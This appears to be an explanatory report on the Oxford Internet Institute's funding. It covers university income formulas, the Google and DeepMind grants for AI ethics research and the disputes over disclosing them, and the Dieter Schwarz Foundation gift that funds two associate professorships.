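# How the Oxford Internet Institute Is Funded: University Income, Technology Company Grants and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation Gift

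## Where the Institute's money comes from

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) is a department of the University of Oxford, set up in 2001, that studies how digital technology affects society. It teaches four postgraduate courses and researches subjects such as online misinformation, platform work and the governance of artificial intelligence. Its budget is part of the university's, and its income comes from students, public research funding, outside grants and invested gifts. Its researchers study technology companies and advise governments on how to regulate them, so it matters who pays for the work. Private funders with a direct connection to AI include Google and its sister company DeepMind, which paid for research on AI ethics in the past, and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity that made a large gift in 2021.

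### The founding money

The Shirley Foundation, the charity of the software entrepreneur Dame Stephanie Shirley, gave £10 million to start the institute. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which then distributed public money to English universities, gave £5 million. The University of Oxford's press release of 4 May 2001, *e-Research*, gives both sums, and Andrew Graham's *The Origins of the Oxford Internet Institute* (2019) confirms them from letters and minutes. Graham, an economist and later Master of Balliol College, wrote nearly all of the proposals and raised the money, so he knew the events first-hand but is hardly detached. He did send a draft to the other main participants, including Shirley.

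Graham and Shirley agreed provisional terms at their first meeting, in September 2000. The money would go only to this project, which would be a new institute on a site that Balliol owned. Oxford would seek roughly matching funds from the government. No other private benefactor would come in at the start, although large corporations would be welcome. Shirley also sent £100,000 "at risk" to get the planning going. (Graham leaves open whether this came on top of the £10 million.)

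The original plan was for an endowment of £20 million, half private and half public. At a 4% return, it would have paid for £800,000 of spending a year indefinitely. But HEFCE did not fund endowments. It offered £5 million to spend over five years, or £1 million a year, with no more after that unless it renewed the grant. Officials and ministers had encouraged Graham to expect a second £5 million, but he had no valid written promise of it. By 2006 HEFCE had a new chief executive and had closed the fund that paid the first grant. In 2007, after much lobbying, it gave another £1 million outright and £0.75 million on condition that the university matched it.

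HEFCE therefore contributed £6.75 million, £3.25 million less than a full match. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Our History* describes the founding gift as "matched" by HEFCE, which is wrong by Graham's figures. Shirley told him that the missing money caused her foundation "acute irritation".

Graham says the possibility of the founding donor, Shirley, shaping the research "simply never arose", and that she influenced only the speed of the project. His June 2000 proposal, written before he approached her, recommended that there be "no capture, especially by donors". In June 2001 he told Times Higher Education, for its article *Internet flagship steams ahead*, that the founders were proud of their independence from government and from any major company. No one has produced evidence against Graham's account, but it is a founder's own testimony about his benefactor.

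The gift had a lasting effect on the institute's structure. Graham and a colleague wanted the OII to be a free-standing department, and they made this part of the case that persuaded the foundation to give. The chair of Oxford's social studies board tried several times to put the OII under an existing department, but failed. Oxford departments can admit their own students, but institutes within them cannot, so the OII could collect a share of student fees once it began teaching. Graham says those fees and research income kept the OII going when the second £5 million did not arrive.

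### The income shares for 2024-25

Tuition fees are now the largest source of income in the Oxford Internet Institute's published figures. For 2024-25, the institute reported that 48% of its income came from fees, 33% from research, 14% from trust fund endowments and 5% from other activity. It gave no total in pounds.

The OII names eight bodies under "other income", which covers activity other than teaching and research. Three are companies: RELX, the analytics group that owns the publisher Elsevier; Codesmith, an American coding school; and Terrasia Consulting. The others are the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the University of Pennsylvania, McMaster University and the University of Helsinki. The OII did not publish how much each one paid or what for. Google and DeepMind are not on the list,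 but this shows very little, because a research grant would not be listed there.

The 33% for research is hard to interpret because it combines two kinds of money, which the OII calls "Research JRAM" and overheads from projects.

Oxford uses a formula called the Joint Resource Allocation Method (JRAM) to divide central teaching and research income among its colleges and departments. According to *The JRAM*, the university's 2021 explanation of the method, about a quarter of the university's total income passes through it. This money comes mainly from course fees and public block grants. Research grants, overheads and endowment income are excluded and go directly to whoever earned them.

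The research money comes from Research England, part of the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Research England allocates roughly £2 billion a year to English universities, according to UKRI. The largest part, about £1.3 billion, depends on the volume and quality of each university's research as measured in the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national assessment. Oxford's research block grant for 2026-27 is £174.2 million, according to Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables*.

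Oxford then divides its assessment-based grant by subject and by the number of researchers it entered in the assessment. A formula splits the sum for each researcher between department and college according to the type of post. In a social science such as economics, the department keeps 95% of the sum for a professor but 41% for a standard associate professor, whose college bears more of the cost. The resulting sums go to Oxford's academic divisions, which may redistribute the money internally, according to the University of Oxford's *Joint Resource Allocation Method (JRAM)*. No company or foundation takes part in any of these steps.

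Private money does affect the JRAM in one way. Research England pays universities supplements for research income from charities and from business, and Oxford passes both on to the departments that won the income. For 2021/22 Oxford forecast rates of 18p per pound of charity income and 11.7p per pound of business income. The charity supplement applies only where a charitable body awards the money through peer review.

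The 33% appears to leave out the main part of each grant, which is direct costs such as researchers' salaries, fieldwork and equipment. The OII has not said this, and the evidence is indirect. Its description of the research line mentions overheads but no other project money. The University of Oxford's budget for 2022/23 also has two ledgers for each department. The OII's departmental ledger had £4.97 million of income, including £3.03 million from the JRAM, £0.91 million in research overheads and £0.69 million from trusts and investments. A separate ledger had £3.59 million of externally funded research. Trusts and investments made up 14% of the first ledger, the same share that the OII published for endowments two years later. External research made up 42% of the two ledgers combined, a larger share than the entire research line for 2024-25. University of Oxford guidance for 2025/26 budgets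 still has separate summaries for the two ledgers.

This makes a large difference to the picture. Suppose that external research in 2024-25 stood in the same proportion to departmental income as in the 2022/23 budget. The shares would then look roughly like this:

| Source | Published share, 2024-25 | Rough share with external research included |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition fees | 48% | 28% |
| Research | 33% | 61% |
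| Trust fund endowments | 14% | 8% |
| Other | 5% | 3% |

The right-hand column is only an estimate that combines one year's budget with another year's percentages. Still, grant income would have to fall a lot for fees to become the largest source again. External money also paid for most of the institute's posts in the 2022/23 budget, about 38 of 67 full-time equivalents.

It also means the 48% isn't comparable with the figure for the whole sector. Fees and education contracts made up 52% of UK universities' income in 2024-25, according to Times Higher Education's *How UK higher education’s financial model broke in 2024-25*, but that is a share of all income, including project money.

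The percentages also don't show who the research funders are. According to the University of Oxford's *External research income*, research councils and UK charities each provided 23% of the whole university's external research income in 2023/24, and industry provided 19%. These shares can't be assumed to apply to the OII, because medical sciences accounted for 65% of Oxford's external research in the 2022/23 budget, and an institute of social scientists probably has a rather different set of funders. The OII refers readers to its project pages for the funders of individual projects.

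### A grant worked through

The published shares may include only a small part of a grant. Suppose a three-year project at the OII has a full cost of £500,000, made up of £300,000 in direct costs and £200,000 in overheads, the project's share of buildings, administration and other common services.

UK research councils normally pay 80% of full cost, so a council would pay £400,000 towards a £500,000 project. Of that grant, £300,000 covers the direct costs and goes into the external research ledger, and £100,000 goes to the department as overheads. The university has to find the remaining £100,000 of the project's cost elsewhere, and its block grant helps to fill such gaps. The University of Oxford's *Reflecting on our financial position* lists under-recovery of research costs among the difficulties facing the whole sector. If the reading of the OII's figures above is right, only £100,000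 of this £400,000 grant would count towards its 33%.

If a charitable foundation paid for the same project but covered only direct costs, it would give £300,000 and no overheads, and none of its money would appear in the published research line. If the award went through peer review, Research England's charity supplement would add about £54,000 at the 2021/22 rate, spread over several years. That sum would reach the OII through the JRAM, so the grant would show up in the published percentages only as public money.

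The institute has received sizeable grants from foundations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Oxford Internet Institute* entry lists grants of $999,127 in 2018 and $500,000 in 2019 from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The entry does not link the money to a project, but the institute's projects it names include the Computational Propaganda Project, which studies the use of automated accounts and social media to manipulate public opinion, and Fairwork, which assesses working conditions on digital platforms.

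Research council grants also come with a defined question and an end date. In the 1990s, Graham held one from the Economic and Social Research Council to study how citizens could best get access to the information becoming available on the internet. When a minister suggested in 2001 that he apply to the same council for the money to found the OII, Graham objected that research councils gave "soft" money, for three to five years at most, and that he was trying to create something permanent.

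### What a funder can influence

One of the main differences between types of gift is how long the money lasts. In a 2016 brochure, the Oxford Internet Institute priced its professorship in information ethics at £3.6 million in perpetuity or £1.44 million for ten years. Both prices work out to £144,000 a year, and the permanent one assumes a 4% return, the same rate Graham had used in 2001. The institute priced a senior research fellowship at £354,183 for three years and told prospective donors that this could create a stream of research and teaching "in an area of interest to the funder".

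A donor who endows a professorship has most of their influence at the start. They can choose information ethics as its subject rather than, say, competition policy, and a permanent post keeps the department working on that subject for decades. After that they have little to bargain with, because the university already holds the capital and the professor does not need them to renew anything. A donor who funds a professorship for ten years has more bargaining power later, since the department has to find new money as the end approaches and the original donor is the obvious person to ask.

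With a project grant, the funder has a say much more often. It chooses which proposals to support, usually agrees the topic and timetable, and can decline to fund the next project. None of this requires the funder to interfere with the findings. The OII relied on grants for over half of its posts in the 2022/23 budget, which gave its researchers a practical reason to propose work that someone would pay for. Grants from public funders create the same incentive, although research councils, unlike companies, have no products to sell.

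An unrestricted donation gives the donor no formal say over the work, though the hope of a further gift could make a department reluctant to upset a generous donor. The OII would like more of this kind of money, and argues on its current giving page that flexible funding allows it to respond quickly and "act where the need is greatest". It does not seem to receive much. The 2022/23 budget included £80,000 under donations and other grants, less than 2% of departmental income, and some of that may not have been unrestricted.

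### Safeguards and disclosure

Oxford runs some of the checks on these pressures at university level. Its Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding considers money whose source or purpose raises ethical or reputational concerns, and its conflict of interest policy requires staff to declare outside interests that could affect their university work. Both deal with problems in a particular gift or person. They are less suited to detecting a gradual shift in funding towards certain subjects, because each grant may be proper on its own.

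The Oxford Internet Institute's *Transparency* page describes two boards within the department. The Steering Board sets the department's overall direction and oversees its activities. Its members are the OII's leaders and representatives of its academic and administrative staff, so funders have no seats on it as funders. The Advisory Board, whose members the Steering Board appoints for two-year terms, advises on projects and public engagement and helps the OII to "secure new funding and partnership opportunities". An advisory board that helps to raise money is not an independent check on where the money comes from. The university's Social Sciences Division regularly reviews the OII's five-year budget plans, and outside funders occasionally audit the projects they fund.

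Disclosure is the other safeguard. At the start of June 2026, the OII's giving page still listed the income shares for 2024-25 and the eight names under "other income". By 28 June the OII had redesigned the page, and the new version had no breakdown. That month, the Transparency page referred readers to the giving page for funding sources. It is unclear whether the OII moved the figures elsewhere on its site or dropped them, and a routine redesign could explain either.

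Even the earlier version contained less detail than another Oxford institute publishes. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism and belongs to the university's politics department, also has no separate accounts, but each year it publishes a list of its funders with a size bracket for each contribution. Brackets are imprecise. When Cherwell (2025), an Oxford student newspaper, added up the university's bracketed figures for China-linked funding from 2017 to 2024, it could only place the total between £57 million and £99 million. But with a bracket beside RELX or Codesmith, readers could at least have seen whether the sum was closer to £5,000 or £100,000.

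## Google and DeepMind grants for research on AI ethics

In June 2019 the New Statesman, a British political magazine, reported that Google and DeepMind had paid for research at the OII on the ethics of AI. *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams 2019) identified two papers by OII researchers that did not mention DeepMind's funding. The institute would not say how much its Google grants were worth. The sums may have been small, but they paid for research on how to hold companies like Google and DeepMind to account.

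The researchers were the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. All three commented publicly on AI. In 2019 Floridi also advised the UK's data protection regulator and sat on the board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He had also served on Google's short-lived AI ethics board.

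### The 2017 article and the two grants

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would not entitle people to an explanation when a machine made a decision about them. Researchers, journalists and public bodies had been saying that it would. The three posted their article online on 24 January 2017, and the journal International Data Privacy Law published it that June. The GDPR came into force in 2018.

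Their argument distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A bank that uses automated credit scoring can tell all its applicants what kinds of data the system uses and what the scores are for. It can also tell one applicant, after the decision, how the system weighed her data to produce her score. The GDPR mentions the second kind only in Recital 71, part of a preamble that is not legally binding, although the popular claim was that the law guaranteed it. The binding Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues read as general information about the system and called a "right to be informed". An earlier draft of the law contained a right to explanation, and legislators appear to have left it out on purpose.

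This conclusion was convenient for companies that use automated decisions. A duty to explain every decision could have had "unprecedented economic consequences" in Europe, according to *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a case study of Wachter's work that Oxford entered in the 2021 national research assessment. But the article also warned that the GDPR risked being "toothless" and proposed legislation to strengthen it.

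Other lawyers, Selbst and Powles (2017), disputed its reading in the same journal, arguing in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the right was not "illusory". The website DataEthics quotes their conclusion that the "meaningful information" in Articles 13 to 15 is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it.

The article named three funders, none of them a company: the Alan Turing Institute, a project of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and Oxford's John Fell Fund. The authors declared no conflicts of interest.

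According to Williams, the same researchers then received a grant from Google. According to a page on the OII's website, the grant covered the ethical and legal principles behind the debate on auditing automated decisions, and the policies shaping that debate. An OII spokesperson said the money had paid for a workshop inside Google. The OII was already working on the subject with university money. Its *Ethical auditing for accountable automated decision making* describes a project that the John Fell Fund supported from December 2016 to October 2017.

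Later in 2017 DeepMind agreed to fund a project on accountable algorithms, which Wachter led and which also supported some of Mittelstadt's work. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Explainable and accountable algorithms and automated decision-making in Europe* lists DeepMind as the funder and dates the project from January 2018 to January 2019. The researchers were to study how to make hard-to-interpret AI models accountable, and what codes of practice could prevent biased or discriminatory results. Also in January 2018, the OII began a related project funded by the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. It ran until June 2021, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Ethical auditing for automated decision making*.

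### The dispute over disclosure

Williams asked the OII for papers that acknowledged money from Google or DeepMind. It supplied four, all written or published in or after April 2019. That is a reasonable date for papers from a project that had ended in January, but the magazine also began its enquiries around then, so the four papers are weak evidence of earlier practice. Williams then found two others by Wachter and Mittelstadt, published since January 2018, that dealt with algorithmic accountability and did not acknowledge DeepMind.

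Whether the two papers should have mentioned DeepMind's funding depends on which disclosure rule applies. An Oxford spokesperson said that publications always acknowledge any funding that "has supported the work". Under that rule, the omission matters only if DeepMind's money helped pay for the papers, and Williams did not establish that it had. Other academics told Williams that authors would normally disclose any corporate funding in the area of a paper's topic, which would require both papers to mention DeepMind regardless of who paid for them. This broader rule is more useful to readers, who cannot check which grant paid for which month of an author's time.

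The OII's refusal to give the value of its Google grants is harder to defend, because many other organisations Williams contacted did give figures. The only figure Williams obtained for Oxford was at least £17 million from Google, but this went to the university as a whole and much of it was for technical research, so it can't be used to estimate what the OII received.

The OII replied that only a small proportion of its funding came from business, that its website gave details of all its corporate supporters, and that external funding did not compromise its research. It added that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently written papers that acknowledged DeepMind's funding, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation.

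The small proportion is less reassuring than it seems, because a company could pay for a senior researcher's entire post and still look insignificant in the department's accounts. In its 2016 brochure, the OII priced a senior research fellow at about £118,000 a year, which is less than 1.5% of the income in its 2022/23 budget.

DeepMind said it had supported Oxford through several "unrestricted donations", but its website linked its support to a named OII project. Both descriptions can be true if the OII proposed the project and DeepMind attached no conditions, or if DeepMind was referring to other gifts. Only the agreement between DeepMind and the OII would show whether either was the case.

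The record of DeepMind's funding became clearer when Oxford's case study for the 2021 assessment listed the company among the funders of Wachter's research. The same researchers' next programme had other funders, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (2019) lists as the Miami Foundation, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, EPSRC and Luminate. An auditing project that ran from 2021 to 2024 was funded by the Wellcome Trust, the Sloan Foundation and NHSx, a digital unit of the health service, according to the institute's *Trustworthiness auditing for AI*.

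It is unclear from this whether technology companies fund OII research now, because the names the institute published for 2024-25 left out research grants. In *Personal Reflections on Twenty-Five Years of the Oxford Internet Institute*, Dutton (2026), the OII's founding director, calls preserving the independence of its research "a significant challenge", but he was writing about the heated politics of AI and social media and did not mention company grants.

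### Arguments over company funding

Google's funding of academics had already caused a row in 2017, when the Campaign for Accountability, an American pressure group, listed 329 papers published since 2005 on policy questions that mattered to Google. The group said Google had funded all of them in some way. Cherwell's *Oxford academics involved in Google’s push to influence public policy* reported payments of between £3,900 and £310,000 for work on subjects such as privacy, copyright and competition law. The campaign claimed that most of the papers supported Google's positions, and that in 66% of cases the authors had not disclosed the funding. The Oxford authors had disclosed theirs. Google called the campaign's report "highly misleading".

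The campaign had itself received money from Oracle, a software company that was fighting Google in court. Williams describes this as emerging later, but according to Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Google had raised it in its 2017 reply. They point out that Google was relying on the argument it rejected in its own case, that a company's money gives readers a reason to doubt research. Oracle's interest is a good reason to check how the campaign decided that a paper was "funded" or "supportive", though it doesn't make the list of papers false.

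Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, wrote in the journal Nature in 2019 that a university "abdicates its central role" if it takes a company's money for research on the ethics, politics or law of that company's main business. The objection does not apply to a Google grant for faster chips, but it does apply to a grant for AI ethics research even if nobody interferes with the results. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes Benkler as calling companies' input "essential". In Benkler's view, though, companies should not have the power to frame the research on how their own systems affect society.

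Lina Dencik, co-director of the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, told Williams that such funding creates "a level of dependency", especially when universities press academics to raise outside money. This is the stronger point for the OII because many of its posts depend on grants.

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure how common such ties were among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto who had published at least one paper on AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Counting student funding and past employment raised the number to 32. But these are four rich departments close to the industry, and an internship many years ago is a much weaker tie than a current grant.

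The companies and universities reply that funding research is different from controlling it. Google told Williams that it funds "discrete pieces of research", requires institutions to disclose its funding and often disagrees with what the recipients publish. Oxford cites academic freedom and its own checks on donations, though it confirmed that it had not rejected any offer from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft in the previous five years. By then, Facebook had promised $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon and the US National Science Foundation had each committed up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI.

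The best argument for working with companies is that they hold the data and systems, and academics who refuse all contact may leave studying them to the companies' own employees. Even some of the sharpest critics accept this. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) reject "an absolute firewall" because collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get and can bring their ideas into real products.

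However, access and funding are separate issues. Benkler wants governments to make companies share data and to fund the independent research themselves. If they did both, access would no longer be a reason to take company grants. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the European Commission's expert group, proposed a large public-interest version of this, with a European ethics centre and a network of 720 professorships in the applied ethics of AI. Until public funders provide something comparable, refusing company money will probably mean that academics do less of this research.

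### Industrial selection

A company can influence a field even if every researcher works honestly and none of them changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers are split equally between two methods, one of which tends to produce results that suit a company. Each researcher publishes two papers a year, so each method yields ten. If the company funds the five researchers who use the method that suits it, and they double their output, that method will account for two-thirds of the papers.

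Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's 2025 article, which draws on earlier work in the philosophy of science, gives an example of this process, called industrial selection, from heart medicine. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding often made those scientists prominent, which gave them more influence over the field.

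In the OII case, Google's grant came after the 2017 article, so it cannot have caused the article's conclusion. (Cherwell described Google as a key funder of the OII in the summer of 2017, without giving a sum or a date, but the 2017 article's own list of funders does not include Google.) A grant that follows the article is also what one would expect under industrial selection, because a company has to know a researcher's views before it can choose the researcher for them.

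Some of the work suited the industry. In a paper published in 2018, Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed "counterfactual explanations", which tell people what would have changed a decision. A bank might say that it refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. This helps the applicant without requiring the bank to reveal how its model works. The University of Oxford presents protecting commercial interests as one of the method's advantages. In September 2018, Google added such explanations to a tool for testing AI models, and in 2020 Amazon adopted a measure of bias that the three researchers had developed.

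But the researchers also made it harder for companies to avoid regulation. In a 2017 article, they pointed out that a business could escape the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions by giving a human a token role in the process. European data protection authorities closed that loophole in guidelines in 2018 and recommended the article in their reading list. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments for a right to explanation that matched Wachter's evidence, but these did not pass. Oxford wrote this account to score well in the research assessment, so it has a reason to emphasise the impact, but the guidelines and amendments are public documents.

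Williams reported that two papers on algorithmic accountability did not acknowledge the funding, but did not say that they favoured the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla overstate this when they cite Williams's investigation for the claim that the academics, once funded, published more policy papers "in line with industry positions" without disclosing the connection.

Google and DeepMind may have selected these researchers because their views were convenient, but nobody has shown that they did. Showing it would require knowing whom else the companies considered, whether they passed over people with less convenient views, and how much extra work the grants made possible. None of this is in the public record. The grants also have an ordinary explanation, which is that the companies had to prepare for the GDPR and these researchers had just written a prominent article about it. The British Academy,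 which had no product to protect, funded OII work on a similar subject at the same time.

### Studies of industry ties

Patterns of selection are easier to look for across a whole field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media by 1,210 authors in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records for "disclosable ties" to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, meaning funding, collaboration or employment within the period covered by the journal's competing-interest rules (three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science).

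They found ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Under rules like these, DeepMind's project would have counted as a tie for Wachter for at least three years after it ended, even for papers it did not fund. The two papers Williams found would therefore not have been unusual. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute such omissions to lax norms and a lack of awareness, and say readers should not take them as deliberate concealment.

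Only 21% of the authors had any tie to a company, and the top 10% of authors had 79% of the total years of funding or collaboration, counting each company separately. Ties were more common than expected in research on how users share misinformation, and less common in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms from the platforms. Selection could explain this pattern, but so could company money changing researchers' priorities, and the study's results don't distinguish between the two.

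Its definition of a tie is broad. A paper has a tie if any one of its authors does, and collaboration with a company's employees counts even if no money was involved. Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie. But public records miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with the CVs of journal editors, the records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers did not release their data, because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't easily check the classifications. They also declared modest ties, including conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta. The study is about social media and did not assess the OII or research on AI ethics.

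A larger study of AI papers, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, although it deals mostly with technical work. About 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 had company funding. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers.

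The study's headline result is that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of those with other funding. This result is less reliable than the medians because the percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers, a calculation that favours smaller groups. The medians also don't show that company money caused the extra citations. Companies may fund researchers who are already well known, or papers that introduce widely used software. Gnewuch and Ruas also relied on the funding that papers acknowledged, so a paper that left out its company grant would have been counted in one of the comparison groups.

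## What the Dieter Schwarz Foundation gift pays for

On 28 October 2021 the University of Oxford and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation signed an agreement to fund new posts and AI research at the OII. The foundation is the charity of Dieter Schwarz, the German owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Its gift covered several things, including two academic posts with no published end date, whereas DeepMind had paid for a one-year project.

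The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation and Oxford announce major research collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2021) lists four parts:

- a place for the OII in the Schwarzman Centre, a new university building, as a "node" of a global AI research hub
- a research programme on AI, government and policy, led by a new associate professor
- a research programme on AI and work, led by a second new associate professor
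- research and other activities with the campus that the Technical University of Munich (TUM) runs in Heilbronn, a city in south-west Germany.

Neither Oxford nor the foundation appears to have published the sum. The OII called it "one of the largest single gifts" it had received since 2001, as did the University of Oxford in *Dieter Schwarz Foundation and Oxford announce major research collaboration on artificial intelligence*. That description is loose, because a gift much smaller than the £10 million the Shirley Foundation gave at the start could still rank among the largest.

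On the OII's 2016 price list, two professorships would have cost £7.2 million to fund permanently, two and a half times the £2.88 million needed to fund them for ten years. These figures give some idea of scale, but they can't be used to estimate the gift, because associate professors earn less than full professors, costs have risen since 2016, and the money also had to cover the other parts of the agreement.

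### The two associate professors

The OII announced in March 2023 that it had appointed the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey to the AI and Work post, and he started on 1 May. *Associate Professor of AI and Work appointed* (Frey, 2023) confirms that the foundation's money supports the post. Frey was already at Oxford, where he had founded a programme on the future of work at the Oxford Martin School, another of the university's research centres. A 2013 study he co-wrote, on how susceptible jobs are to computerisation, has more than 12,000 citations, and the Bank of England and President Obama's economic advisers used its method.

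Frey's recent research includes an estimate of how machine translation has affected translators. In January 2026 the OII's Bluesky feed quoted him as telling CNN that "roughly 28,000 more jobs for translators" would have been added without it. The estimate compares the actual number of translators with the number there would have been without the technology, which nobody can observe. The 28,000 are therefore jobs that employers never created, rather than jobs that translators lost. An occupation can keep growing and still have fewer jobs than it would have had otherwise. According to the OII's summary of the interview, Frey said that machine translation has slowed job growth and has not yet displaced people on a mass scale, but that deeper effects on livelihoods are likely.

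Frey still directs the Future of Work programme at the Oxford Martin School and is its Oxford Martin Citi Fellow, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Carl-Benedikt Frey*. A paper of his could come out of his work there, his job at the institute or both, so only its acknowledgements, not his job title, would show who funded it.

Chris Russell, a computer scientist, took up the AI, Government and Policy post on 1 September 2023. Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations with Wachter and Mittelstadt, had been a research affiliate of the OII since 2019 and helped to found its Governance of Emerging Technology programme, which studies accountability and fairness in algorithms. His earlier work includes one of the first causal approaches to algorithmic fairness. Researchers can use such an approach to test, for example, whether a lender's system would have made the same decision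 about an applicant if she had belonged to a different ethnic group. Removing ethnicity from the data doesn't answer that question, because a postcode or a school can carry much of the same information.

Some of Russell's current work seems to be funded separately from the foundation's programme on AI, government and policy. In 2025 the OII advertised for a researcher to work under him and Mittelstadt on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. According to the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher* advertisement, that post is funded until 30 June 2029, more than two and a half years after the foundation's programme was due to finish.

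Russell joined the OII from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, according to the OII's announcement of his appointment. This is a more direct connection to a technology company than anything in the terms of the gift. Under the journal rules described above, he would have to declare a job that ended in the summer of 2023 in any relevant paper he published in Science until 2028. The job also gave him first-hand knowledge of how a large company builds these systems, which is useful to a department that studies them.

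The gift should be easier to disclose than DeepMind's grant was, because a donor who pays a professor's salary supports nearly everything the professor writes in that job. The donor's name is also part of both job titles, although academic papers often give only an author's department.

### How permanent the posts are

The professorships and the two research programmes have different funding arrangements. When the two sides signed the agreement, the foundation's managing director, Reinhold Geilsdoerfer, spoke of "the endowment of these professorships", which suggests permanent posts. The OII's pages for the programmes both give dates of October 2021 to October 2026, which suggests a five-year grant.

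The University of Oxford's *The Dieter Schwarz Associate Professorship in Artificial Intelligence, Government and Policy Fund* (2022) sets the rules for the posts and created one fund for each. The regulation took effect on 18 March 2022 and has no end date. Each fund pays the professor's salary, expenses and associated overheads. If other money covers some of these costs, Oxford can spend the fund's income on the professor's research instead.

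Oxford holds the foundation's money as "expendable endowment", which means the university can spend the capital as well as the returns. The regulation also allows for permanent endowment, whose capital can't be spent, but only if a donor gives money on the express understanding that Oxford will treat it that way. When the regulation mentions income from such money, it adds the words "if any".

How long an expendable fund lasts depends on its size. Suppose a post costs £144,000 a year, the OII's 2016 figure for a full professor, and investments return 4% a year after inflation. A fund of £3.6 million would earn £144,000 a year and could pay for the post indefinitely. A fund of £2.5 million would earn £100,000 in the first year, so Oxford would have to take the other £44,000 from the capital. Each year the returns would shrink and the withdrawal would grow, and the money would run out after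 about 30 years. A fund of £1.44 million would last about 13 years.

The foundation's word "endowment" was therefore accurate, but it doesn't mean the posts will last forever. They could be permanent if the funds are large enough or if someone adds to them, which the regulation allows. The OII's published accounts don't show how large these funds are, because they report income from all its trust fund endowments as a single figure, 14% of total income in 2024-25.

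Frey's and Russell's jobs may be more secure than the funds that pay for them. The regulation puts both professors under Oxford's general rules for associate professors. The University of Oxford's *Job Description and Selection Criteria* describes another OII associate professorship, in social data science, as "permanent upon completion of a successful review" within the first five years. If Frey's and Russell's contracts follow the same pattern, Oxford would have to find their salaries elsewhere once a fund ran out.

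The regulation also has the university's Social Sciences Divisional Board administer the funds and gives the foundation no role in running them. To spend the money on anything other than the two posts, Oxford would need the approval of Congregation, its parliament of academics and senior staff, and then of the King in Council. The foundation's main influence over the posts was therefore its choice of their subjects, which are broad: AI, government and policy for one, and technology, society, AI and work for the other.

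### The two research programmes

The programmes began as soon as Oxford signed the agreement, but the people meant to lead them arrived later, Frey 18 months into the five years and Russell 22 months in. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy* and *Research Programme on AI & Work*, the money pays for projects by other academics and by doctoral students, as well as the work with Heilbronn.

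Eight doctoral students received funding for 12-month projects in November 2023. Felix Simon planned to study what companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta want from news organisations. Yung Au planned to review international standards for the AI that governments use for surveillance, and Marta Ziosi asked whether evidence of bias in predictive tools could help Chicago communities challenge over-policing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation* (2023) announcement also describes Dylan Thurgood's experiment on whether news stories about climate change are more persuasive when AI writes them.

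Five members of the faculty then received money for 12-month projects starting in April 2024, which they describe in Eccles, Hertog and colleagues (2024), in *Dieter Schwarz Foundation Project Awards announced*:

| Researcher | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Kathryn Eccles | How AI image generators affect the standing of professional photographers |
| Ekaterina Hertog | How parents use monitoring apps in looking after their children |
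| Vili Lehdonvirta | Why computing is moving from people's own machines back to a few companies' data centres |
| Adam Mahdi | Whether language models can write reliable reports from medical notes and communicate well with patients |
| Helen Margetts | Whether people would be more willing to share information with government through a conversational AI system |

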